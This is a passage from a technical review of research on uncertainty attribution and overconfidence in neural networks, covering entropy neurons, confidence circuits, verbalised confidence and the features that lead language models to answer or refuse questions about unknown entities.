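Breaking a rule raises the score by exactly that rule's weight $w_i$, so the score can be attributed to individual rules without approximation. A classifier could correctly label a blue stop sign with high confidence while the detector flags it for its colour. The explanation is only as accurate as the networks that recognise properties such as colour, and these can also fail on outliers.

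*Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) maps where an image looks familiar to a detector. It cuts the image into overlapping crops and scores each one separately with detectors based on CLIP, an image-and-text network. For some outliers that a standard detector accepted, the maps show regions that looked familiar enough to make the whole image pass. However, a crop is a new input, so its score may differ from what the same region contributes to the full image's score.

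### Attributing an ensemble's disagreement

Early work on explaining uncertainty looked for changes to the input that would reduce it. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) uses a generative model to find a realistic input, close to the original, on which the network is more certain. The differences between the two inputs show what made the network uncertain, and people who saw these examples predicted the network's behaviour better. Many different changes can reduce the uncertainty, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) produces a varied set of them.

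Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, instead used Shapley values to divide the entropy among the input features. For the cow on grass, entropy falls from 0.69 nats with both features absent to 0.19 with both present. Grass contributes −0.36 nats to this change and fur −0.14. The same procedure can be applied to other quantities, and *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the choice of quantity determines which aspect of the uncertainty the values describe.

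With an ensemble, the uncertainty is often the variance $s^2$ of the members' predictions. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, compute an ordinary attribution for every member and take the covariance of these attributions across the ensemble. If each member $m$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_{mi}$, the contribution of features $i$ and $j$ is

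$$R_{ij}=x_i\,x_j\,\operatorname{Cov}_m(w_{mi},w_{mj})$$

and all the contributions add up to $s^2$. A feature adds uncertainty by itself when it is present and the members disagree about its effect. The prediction depends on the average weight, while the uncertainty depends on how much the weights vary.

With two versions of the toy classifier, grass can be the main reason for the label while fur is the main source of the uncertainty. Suppose one version gives grass a weight of 1.9 and fur a weight of −1, and the other gives them 2.1 and 3. Their average score for the cow is still 3, with 2 from grass and 1 from fur. The variance of the score is 4.41, of which fur alone contributes 4, grass alone 0.01, and the two jointly 0.40.

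If both members had given fur a weight of 1 and grass a weight of 2, every contribution would have been zero. Like other ensemble measures, the method does not detect unjustified confidence that all members share.

### Testing uncertainty attributions

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested this covariance method with several underlying attribution methods. They used handwritten digits and wine-quality data with eleven measurements per wine. They ran one network repeatedly with random units or weights switched off, rather than using separate networks. The table shows their eight metrics for the wine data with random units switched off.

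| Metric | What it measures | Better | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | uncertainty left as the top features are replaced | lower | 1.119 | 1.219 |
| Repeatability, cosine | similarity between repeated runs | higher | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Repeatability, ranks | the same, for the order of the features | higher | 0.967 | 0.005 |
| Relative input stability | largest change after small changes to the input | lower | 25.9 | 4.5 |
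| Complexity | how widely the attribution is spread | lower | 1.704 | 2.378 |
| Relative rank improvement | rise in rank of an altered feature | higher | 0.719 | −0.498 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | match with a calculated approximation | higher | 0.916 | 0.626 |
| Conveyance similarity, ranks | the same, for the order of the features | higher | 0.899 | 0.041 |

The last three measure a property that Schiller and colleagues call *conveyance*, which is whether a known increase in uncertainty shows up in the attribution of the feature that caused it. For the rank test, they set one wine measurement to four standard deviations above its mean. If its rank moves from $r$ to $r'$, with 1 for the largest contribution, the result is

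$$\text{RRI}=\frac{r-r'}{r}$$

The other conveyance test uses a linear approximation to estimate how switching off units should change the attributions, then compares the estimate with the attributions the method produced.

The rank test is the closest of these to a test on outliers, but its results need careful interpretation. A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores 0.75, but one that moves from first to fourth scores −3, so random ranks would average below zero, at about −0.65 with eleven features. SHAP's −0.50 is therefore close to what noise would produce, which fits its almost zero rank correlation between runs. Integrated gradients may also do well partly because of how contributions are calculated. In the formula of Bley and colleagues, a feature's own contribution grows with the square of its value, so an extreme value tends to raise its rank even if the ensemble disagrees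 no more than before about its weight.

The table also shows why one metric isn't enough. SHAP had the best input stability of the five attribution methods tested, even though it ranked features in a nearly random order from one run to the next. Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because their sampling breaks an assumption of the covariance method, and both did on most of the other metrics.

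The two kinds of conveyance test were almost uncorrelated (between −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data), which Schiller and colleagues interpret as a sign that the tests measure different things. On the digits, where they inverted patches of pixels, the rank test gave negative averages for every attribution method, and they could not tell whether the attributions or the test caused this. Feature flipping again has the problem of artificial inputs, since replacing a feature can add new uncertainty. Flipping scores from different attribution methods were strongly correlated across wines (0.82) but almost uncorrelated across digits (0.04).

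Some earlier tests relied on the assumption that a feature which causes uncertainty should count against the prediction. Schiller and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model estimates house prices mainly from size. An exceptionally large house gets an uncertain estimate because of its size, but size is still the main reason for the estimate. Uncertainty attributions and prediction attributions may therefore be correct whether they overlap or differ. Schiller and colleagues test only the quality of uncertainty attributions and leave its relationship to the quality of prediction attributions to future work.

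## Can a language model's confidence change while its answer stays the same?

A prediction and its uncertainty can have different causes. In a language model, some components might even set the confidence while others choose the answer. If so, an engineer could explain the answer completely without knowing why the model's confidence was so high.

Language models have two kinds of confidence. The first is token probability. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. This corresponds to the confidence of an image classifier. The second is verbalised confidence, which is the certainty expressed in the model's text, such as "probably" or "85 out of 100". That text is also made of tokens, so a model can give "85" a probability near 1 after giving its answer a probability of only 0.4.

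*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for verbalised confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for confidence based on token probabilities. This comparison favours the token probabilities because they had already been calibrated. A similar correction lowered the error of verbalised confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032. Each kind of confidence helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other, so the two contain partly different information.

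Most experiments on how language models set their confidence study errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. They use trivia questions, exam questions or short logic puzzles, which are probably much like the models' training text. The results can show which components raise or lower confidence, but not whether the same components do so when the input is unfamiliar.

### Neurons that rescale every logit

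Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that change token probabilities while hardly affecting which token comes first. The neurons are in the last MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons near the output. Each one adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's hidden state $x$. Layer normalisation then rescales the hidden state, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into logits. Leaving aside some learned constants,

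$$z=W_U\,\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x)}}$$

where $m(x)$ is the mean of the entries of $x$.

An *entropy neuron* adds a vector that $W_U$ maps almost to zero, so it has hardly any direct effect on the logits. But the vector makes the hidden state longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks every logit by the same factor. This is temperature scaling with a temperature that varies from token to token. Suppose a hidden state has a length of 10 and the top token's logit is 4 higher than that of its only rival, which gives the top token a probability of 0.98. Adding a vector of length 17.3 at right angles doubles the hidden state's length to 20. The difference between the logits falls to 2 and the probability to 0.88, but the same token remains the most likely.

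For this to work, some directions in the unembedding matrix's input must barely change the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, although a matrix of this shape could use all of them, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dozen.

The researchers tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring how much the model's loss changed, first with the divisor free to change and then with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the divisor held constant. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2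 7B, although their effects varied between models.

Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut in interpretability, treats the divisor as constant and would therefore miss these neurons. It can be inaccurate for other components too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared it with the exact direct effects of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small and found that its average error was 49% of the average effect.

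#### Hedging on repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues studied one of these entropy neurons by giving GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once to make 200. In the second half, the model could copy from the first, and its entropy fell sharply, meaning that it concentrated its probability on fewer tokens. The neuron limited this fall. When the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first half, the entropy dropped by up to a further 70%.

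The neuron works as a hedge. On ordinary text it slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but it prevents very large losses when the model confidently predicts the wrong token.

However, the hedge depends partly on the same attention heads as the answer. The heads that detect the repetition and copy the next token also raise the neuron's activation. Disabling one of them lowered the activation considerably, and disabling three brought it close to its level on the first pass. Tracing the copied token back to these heads would therefore have revealed part of the cause of the hedge, but not the neuron that carries it out.

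#### Neurons that favour common or rare tokens

*Token-frequency neurons* change confidence in another way. When a language model is very uncertain, its predictions approach the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text, much as the image classifiers of Kang and colleagues drifted towards the class proportions. Token-frequency neurons move the predictions towards or away from these frequencies. If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$, they act along a direction in the logits with entries

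$$v_i=\log f_i-\text{mean}(\log f)$$

Adding $c$ times this direction to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $f_i^{\,c}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons can easily change the ranking of tokens. Suppose a rare token has a probability of 0.6 and a token 100 times as common has 0.4. With $c=0.1$, the ratio of the common token's probability to the rare token's grows by a factor of 1.58, and the common token becomes the most likely, with a probability of 0.51.

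One token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence, perhaps unexpectedly, by suppressing common tokens. The model tends to predict these tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

### What later work found about entropy neurons

Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing each divisor with a constant, one layer at a time, and briefly retraining the model after each change. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three main entropy neurons at its average value increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the retrained one, which confirms that the neurons act through the divisor.

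The new model was also more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think overconfidence increased too much for the entropy neurons to be the only cause.

The results for their largest model, GPT-2 XL, come closest to a test on outliers. Without layer normalisation, its average loss on a broad text collection was 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Nearly all of that loss came from a tiny share of the texts, on which the model was confidently wrong. When the researchers dropped every text containing tokens that never appeared in the retraining data, the loss was 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original. A constant divisor can't shrink an abnormally large hidden state, so the unfamiliar tokens may have produced the kind of extreme logits that Hein and colleagues' theorem describes. This shows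 that layer normalisation as a whole limits overconfidence on strange text, but not how much the entropy neurons contribute.

Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why confidence changes when developers train a base model further to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after this training, and concluded that they can't account for the change. But the neurons could still differ in how active they are, because training could have changed the earlier layers that activate them.

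Another result suggests that entropy neurons, which mainly control confidence, can also change the answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) studied prompts containing statements that conflict with what a model learned in training. It found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt, and that ablating them significantly changed the text the models wrote. Rescaling all the logits equally can't change which token ranks first, so either the neurons also affect particular tokens directly, or the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which rescaling does change.

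### A circuit for overconfident numbers

Verbalised confidence is easier to separate from the answer, because a model can give its answer first and its confidence afterwards. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The questions came from PopQA, which covers Wikipedia subjects of varying popularity; NQOpen, which is based on Google searches; and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

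To look for the source of unjustified confidence, the researchers selected questions the model had answered wrongly and made a second version of each prompt, replacing the model's answer with the correct one and changing nothing else.

They also needed a measure of confidence that they could trace through the network. A stated number is unsuitable because it changes in steps, so they used the logits just before the model writes it. Let $\mathcal H$ be a set of high scores (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99), $\mathcal L$ a set of low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30), and $z_c$ the logit for the first token of score $c$. The *target-set logit difference* is

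$$\text{TSLD}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal H}z_c-\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal L}z_c$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this measure, so it avoids the problem that Lerma and Lucas demonstrated with heatmaps. When Zhao and colleagues inserted the correct answers, the change in the measure correlated well with the change in the stated number (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

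The models responded to the correct answers in different ways. Sometimes confidence dropped sharply, sometimes it rose, and sometimes it barely changed. The researchers kept only the cases with a sharp drop, since opposite responses would have cancelled out in an average. They then scored each connection between two components $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{score}(a\to b)=\bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}}-\text{out}_a^{\text{correct}}\bigr)\cdot\frac15\sum_{k=0}^{4}\left.\frac{\partial\,\text{TSLD}}{\partial\,\text{in}_b}\right|_{x_k}$$

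The first factor is the difference in $a$'s output between the prompt with the model's own answer and the prompt with the correct answer. The second is the effect of $b$'s input on confidence, averaged over five points $x_k$ between the two prompts. A connection scores highly if its signal differs between the prompts and confidence is sensitive to that signal.

The 3,000 highest-scoring connections formed a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. They made up less than 0.6% of the connections in either model but reproduced more than 70% of the effect on their own. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the TSLD on PopQA and NQOpen. For Qwen on PopQA, the TSLD fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

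Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen they were mainly MLP layers, while Llama also depended on a few attention heads. At least eight of Qwen's ten most important components on PopQA were also in the top ten for the other two collections. The components partly pass on the same signal, so their separate effects don't add up to their combined effect. Ablating Qwen's top ten one at a time lowered the TSLD by a total of about 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowered it by only 8.5.

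### How separate is the circuit from the answer?

The design guarantees that confidence can change while the answer stays the same. The answer is already in the prompt when the model rates its confidence. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones in these models, so an intervention at the last position can't change the answer.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on Qwen, this time tracing the logit of the answer, which helps show whether the same components also choose the answer. Their overlap figures imply that the two circuits share three of their top ten components and seven of their top twenty. This overlap is small, but two unrelated lists of ten from about 600 components would usually share none. Many of the components are whole MLP layers with thousands of neurons, so both circuits can use the same layer without using the same features. The scores of individual connections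 were almost uncorrelated between the two circuits, which supports the view that they are separate.

A control experiment makes the circuit look less independent. Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's answer with other answers besides the correct one. In the example below, the question is about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Change in TSLD | Top ten components shared with main circuit |
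|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Correct answer, other wording | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence fell about as much for "priest" as for "politician". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit reflects the model's commitment to its answer and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true.

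This also limits their suggestion that the circuit may impose high confidence by default. A model that rated every answer highly would have been as confident in "priest" as in "architect". The circuit apparently carries some information about whether the answer in the prompt is the one the model would have given, and that information probably depends on the computation that chose the answer. It is unclear how common this is, because the researchers selected questions on which confidence dropped when they inserted the correct answer. For the cases in which confidence rose, they found a different circuit, with none of the same top ten components.

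### Well calibrated but uninformative

Zhao and colleagues next changed the ten most important components while the model rated its answers. In *mean ablation*, they replaced a component's activation with its average over prompts containing the correct answer. In *steering*, they subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt:

$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha\,\bigl(\bar h_{\text{own}}-\bar h_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

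They tested both on all the questions in each collection, including those the model had answered correctly. Mean ablation reduced Llama's expected calibration error on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.018, an apparently excellent result. But calibration error doesn't show whether a model is more confident when it is right. For that, the paper's other measure is more useful. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

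$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A model that gives the same confidence every time does best when that confidence equals its accuracy $a$. Its calibration error is then zero and its Brier score is $a(1-a)$.

Before any intervention, Llama's average stated confidence on PopQA was 77%, and its calibration error was 0.57. If the model was overconfident at every level, the calibration error is the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so its accuracy was about 20%. Stating 20% confidence on every answer would then give a Brier score of 0.160.

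| Llama on PopQA | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Always stating 20% | 0 | 0.160 |

Mean ablation therefore did no better than a constant forecast. The model's confidence after the intervention probably contained little or no information about which answers were right. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown whether it did. Steering at 0.5 had more than three times the calibration error of mean ablation, but its Brier score was better than the constant forecast's, so it must have preserved some of that information.

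On MMLU, even Qwen's best setting had a Brier score of 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence, whatever its accuracy.

Simpler corrections also achieve low calibration error. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on labelled examples, did better than the best steering in all four of the paper's comparisons, with an error of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. The comparison slightly favours steering, because Zhao and colleagues chose its best strength using the same questions on which they report the results. They present steering as a complement to such methods, not as an improvement on them.

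A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a similar pattern. Steering lowered its calibration error from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA, while mean ablation on NQOpen hardly changed it (0.626 to 0.615). The interventions are good evidence that these components affect the confidence a model states, but much weaker evidence that changing them makes the stated confidence more useful.

### When does a model form the confidence it states?

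The circuit acts at the last position before the number, but the model may have formed the judgement behind that number earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then instructions to rate confidence. At the line break, the model had not yet processed those instructions.

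They swapped activations at the line break between questions. When they replaced an activation from a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, as did swaps one position later. This is direct evidence that stated confidence can change while the answer stays the same.

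Steering was most effective at the line break in layers 21 to 25, and at the final position in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model first stores a judgement at the line break and later retrieves it. Blocking attention also supported this. With a short prompt, up to 21% of the ratings changed when the final position could not read the line break. About 10% changed when it could not read the question and answer, the same as in a control.

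The stored judgement is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break. Even with this additional information, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

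Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the position that produces the first token of the answer, and stated confidence didn't change. They take this as evidence that a model evaluates an answer separately from producing it. The evidence is incomplete, because steering at the answer's last token did affect confidence. They excluded that position from further tests because it holds the content of the answer as well as any judgement about it. The information at the line break also comes from the answer's tokens, so the judgement still depends on the answer.

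These results partly conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. Gemma's stated confidence contained information about whether its answers were correct, whereas their circuit in the smaller models was largely insensitive to correctness. The results may differ because the models differ, or because Zhao and colleagues studied only confident mistakes. Their circuit may also be the last stage of the process, which turns a judgement from the line break into a number and inflates it.

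Evidence from a different method seems to support such a gap between a model's judgement and its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, one to predict its stated confidence and one to predict its actual accuracy. The probes explained 85% and 55% of the variation, respectively, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. However, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and perpendicular directions can carry correlated signals if the activations tend to vary along both at once. The swaps by Kumaran and colleagues are stronger evidence because they changed the stated confidence directly.

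### Certainty as the default

A model can also express confidence through the wording of its answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this in Qwen3-4B with short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the story rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil is in the blue one. If the story rules out only the white box, the pencil *might* be in the blue one. The answer was certain in 150 stories and uncertain in 300.

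The model could express uncertainty by using a word such as "might", answering "I don't know", or giving a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was consistently certain when it should have been, but also in many of the stories that left the answer open.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the cause with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a set of activations. The researchers chose features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could" rather than "is" or "did".

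Features common to both kinds of story accounted for most of the activation and pushed the model towards certainty. Uncertainty depended on a small group of dedicated features, 15 of which supplied half of the direct push towards words like "might". The uncertainty features made up 30.2% of the total activation when the model was correctly uncertain, but 16.9% when it was wrongly certain. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is certain by default and expresses uncertainty only when these features are active enough to override that default.

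Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features reduced the share of correctly uncertain answers from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect, and neither did suppressing random features. This shows that certainty doesn't depend on those 20 certainty features, but it could still depend on many weak features of its own that matter only together, as the texture's label does in the toy classifier.

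The researchers then tripled the activation of the 20 uncertainty features in the stories where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Form of uncertainty | Wrongly certain (%) | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14 | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27 | 30 of 82 |
| Score below 5 | 80 | 1 of 241 |

Boosting the same features also improved the model's answers in Chinese and Italian, so they don't just promote particular English words. But Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted them only in stories they already knew the model had got wrong. A practical fix would have to work without knowing which answers were wrong, and it might add doubt where none is justified. In a separate test on ordinary facts, the boost changed "can" to "could" in a statement about starting a fire with kindling.

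Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute the failure on scores to the model's strong preference for 5, which had an average probability of 0.95 in the wrongly certain cases. This may not be the whole explanation. In log-odds, 0.95 is 2.9 above an even chance. In the verbal errors, the uncertain words started with a probability of 0.11, which is 2.1 below an even chance, and the boost overcame that deficit in almost every case. Many of the scores may have had a probability much closer to 1 than the average, but the features may also have little influence on numbers. The scores themselves are hard to interpret, since a model could be completely confident that the story leaves the answer open.

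The study tested one small model, without step-by-step reasoning, on puzzles that require no knowledge of the world. Its clearest successes also don't separate confidence from the answer, because changing "is" to "might", or a definite reply to "I don't know", changes the answer itself. Only the score expressed confidence separately, and the same features had almost no effect on it.

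## Why language models answer confidently about things they do not know

The logic stories in the Qwen3-4B study contain nothing unfamiliar, so they can't show how a language model handles an outlier. An unfamiliar name is the closest thing to an outlier that researchers have traced inside a language model. The question "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" resembles many in the training data, but the model has no facts about anyone of that name. It can output either "I don't know" or the name of a sport.

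### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2, a family of small Google models from 2024, complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

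They then applied sparse autoencoders to the model's activations at the last token of each name. If $f_j$ is the share of names on which feature $j$ is active, its separation score for unknown entities is

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. To avoid features that work only for, say, films, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature with the highest. They found a known-entity feature the same way, with the sign of the score reversed. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, scores peaked around layer 9 of 26. Its unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while its known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

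As a check, they used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows the percentage of titles on which each feature was active.

| Model | Unknown-entity feature | Known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53 | 6 |

The features follow the expected pattern in all three models, but they are far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature.

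A simpler explanation is that the features respond to how predictable a token is, since famous names are easier to complete. Ferrando and colleagues reject this because the correlation between feature activity and token probability was at most 0.07 on ordinary web text. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Gemma 2 2B's known-entity feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If the feature is treated as either on or off, those tokens could be 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest and still produce a correlation of only 0.07, about what the researchers found. This objection to the correlation evidence has less force for the model's unknown-entity feature, where the correlation was zero.

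### What the features do to refusal and recall

Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of one feature's direction to the hidden state.

Adding the unknown-entity feature to Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity feature lowered refusals slightly. The unmodified model declined to give a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with this feature added, it called him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

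These interventions were very strong, because $\alpha$ was about twice the length of the hidden state. Their effect was uneven. When asked about Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player in the dataset, the unsteered model said he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200, the steered model declined to answer, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

In a second experiment, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, which avoids adding anything extreme. Refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals at all. The evidence that the unknown-entity feature promotes refusal is therefore better than the evidence that the known-entity feature promotes invented answers.

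The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather a name into its last token, and later heads copy attributes from there to the position where the model writes its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-entity feature to an unknown name increased it. In the second case, the heads probably read more from a token that holds few facts, so the model would have to guess from generic cues such as "player".

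Ferrando and colleagues compared each change in attention with the effects of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of the ten did in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but significantly more than only one did in Gemma 2 9B.

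When the researchers asked the models whether they were sure they knew an entity, the models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. An internal feature can therefore distinguish known from unknown entities although the model's answers do not.

### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how recognition leads to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. It uses transcoders to build an attribution graph, which maps how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.

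When Haiku continues a text outside the conversation format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a conversation, its reply is an apology for not finding a record of him. Features related to sport also promote naming a sport in the conversation, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to almost any conversation activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features increase this group's activity, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

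The name Michael Jordan activates "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

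This arrangement may explain why Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that appears to detect novelty. If a feature is active by default and suppressed when the model recognizes a name, it will stay active only for unknown names. The model would then be responding to a lack of familiarity, as the familiarity hypothesis proposes for image classifiers.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered with the AlexNet paper, which he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

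For Batson, the known-answer features were inactive and the model refused. For Karpathy, several of them were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Suppressing them made the "can't answer" features much stronger, and eventually the model refused.

A toy calculation shows how this goes wrong. Let $b$ be the default push towards refusal and $k$ the strength of the known-answer features. The remaining push towards refusal is

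$$r=\max(0,\;b-k)$$

and the model refuses if $r$ is greater than the push to give some answer. Suppose that $b$ is 3 and the push to answer is 2. Jordan, with $k=4$, leaves $r=0$ and gets an answer. Batson, with $k=0$, leaves $r=3$ and gets a refusal. Karpathy, with $k=2$, leaves $r=1$, so the model answers. Lowering his $k$ to 0.5 raises $r$ to 2.5 and restores the refusal. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model can recall one of his papers.

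This favours the first view. Recognising a name is usually good evidence that the model can answer, just as fur and grass are usually good evidence of a dog in the toy classifier. The features that correctly prevent a refusal for Jordan also prevent one for Karpathy, when the model should refuse. Suppressing these features removed a confident error, which makes the experiment a small version of the ablation missing from the image studies. The features' weaker activity for Karpathy resembles Oh and colleagues' finding that image outliers activated the core features of their predicted class less than ordinary images did.

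The model handled the unfamiliar names, Batkin and Batson, correctly. It erred on a familiar name when it lacked the requested fact, so the case is better evidence about why wrong answers sound confident than about outliers in general. The known-answer features control only whether the model answers, and the title it gave presumably came from its associations with deep learning. A model can write a title without hedging even if its softmax gives that title a low probability.

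### Can a model detect the missing fact?

Refusal would be more reliable if it depended on the particular fact as well as the name. Researchers disagree about whether models contain a fact-specific signal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes invented answers that have no basis in what the model learned from those that come from a real but misleading association, as Karpathy's supposed paper apparently did. The second kind produced hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, so standard detectors failed on them. This result matches the first view's prediction about errors, but it also supports the third view's warning, because a check on the model's internal state fails in the same cases as the answer.

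*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in a model's activations that separate facts it is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong. It also notes that models invent facts about familiar names as well as new ones. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. One feature, which responds to text such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73.2%.

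These results may be compatible. A detector could reach 73% by catching answers that have no basis while missing most of those that rest on a misleading association. It would then be least useful for errors like the Karpathy one.

### Newer models that recognise names but never refuse

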